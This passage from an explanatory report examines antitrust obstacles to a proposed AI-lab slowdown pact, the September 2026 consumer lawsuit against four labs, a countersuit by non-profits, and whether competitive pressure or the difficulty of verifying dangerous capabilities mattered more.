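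Specialists quoted by Clubic disagree about how antitrust law applies to a joint slowdown, which gives lawyers another reason for caution. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have weakened their legal position by emphasising slower development, when they could have presented a joint safety protocol and treated slower releases as a consequence of it. If the legality of the plan depends on how the labs describe it, a careful lawyer will probably want them to discuss less of it.

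### The consumers' lawsuit

Private plaintiffs acted before any authority did. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order on behalf of subscribers across the country.

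Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked messages or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their evidence of confirmation includes Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption and Chris Lehane's statement that the labs were already talking.

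The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. This narrows their case considerably, because much of what the executives endorsed was government action, and agreeing with an essay is not the same as promising a competitor that you will delay a product. Asianet Newsable's account of the talks also suggests that they concerned safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to restrict something and that subscribers got less for their money as a result.

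Even a weak claim could make labs more cautious. Suppose a court decided a slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less for a year. With 50 million subscribers, the loss would be $600 million, and the damages would be $1.8 billion because antitrust law triples them.

The lawsuit could also discourage labs from asking for permission. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. If courts accept that reasoning, lawyers may advise labs not to raise the question in public, which would make it harder for Congress or the agencies to learn what guidance labs need. Asking the Department of Justice confidentially would be safer.

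The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company split off. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed.

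That same month a group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. They want a California court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders about the danger. If they won, the court order would make all the labs stop at once, so the labs would not need a pact.

### Competition, verification or the law?

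Competitive pressure is the best-supported explanation for what held the labs back, because it affected decisions that antitrust law left entirely to each lab. Anthropic could lawfully have kept its pledge to pause, but it dropped the pledge and gave competition as a reason. That explanation served the company's interests, but the figures it gave investors suggest that a long pause would have been expensive.

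The difficulty of checking what rivals are doing makes this pressure worse. A lab will struggle to obtain "strong evidence" about other labs' models if it can't tell how dangerous its own are. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether its models were dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

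Antitrust law explains only a small part of that difficulty, since labs can use an independent inspector, as Hua and Belfield recommended. Government testers were already doing some of this work. According to aicentral, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models by summer 2026, many of them before release. These tests show what a model can do, but not necessarily whether its developer is keeping its promises, which the embedded evaluators are meant to check.

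Better inspection could make some agreements unnecessary. If evaluators published convincing evidence that all of Anthropic's close competitors had strong safeguards, Anthropic's own policy would require it to match them, even without an agreement. That requirement would not apply if even one close competitor lacked strong safeguards.

Fear of antitrust law probably mattered most for mutual promises to hold back, the one thing that neither inspectors nor separate policies can provide. The legal risk of such promises is real, and the September lawsuit has made it harder to ignore. But the forms of cooperation with the highest legal risk are also the most expensive and the hardest to check, so we can't tell which obstacle kept the labs from trying them. A waiver would remove only the legal obstacle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could then promise each other a delay, but they would still have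 to decide whether to keep that promise if Meta carried on.
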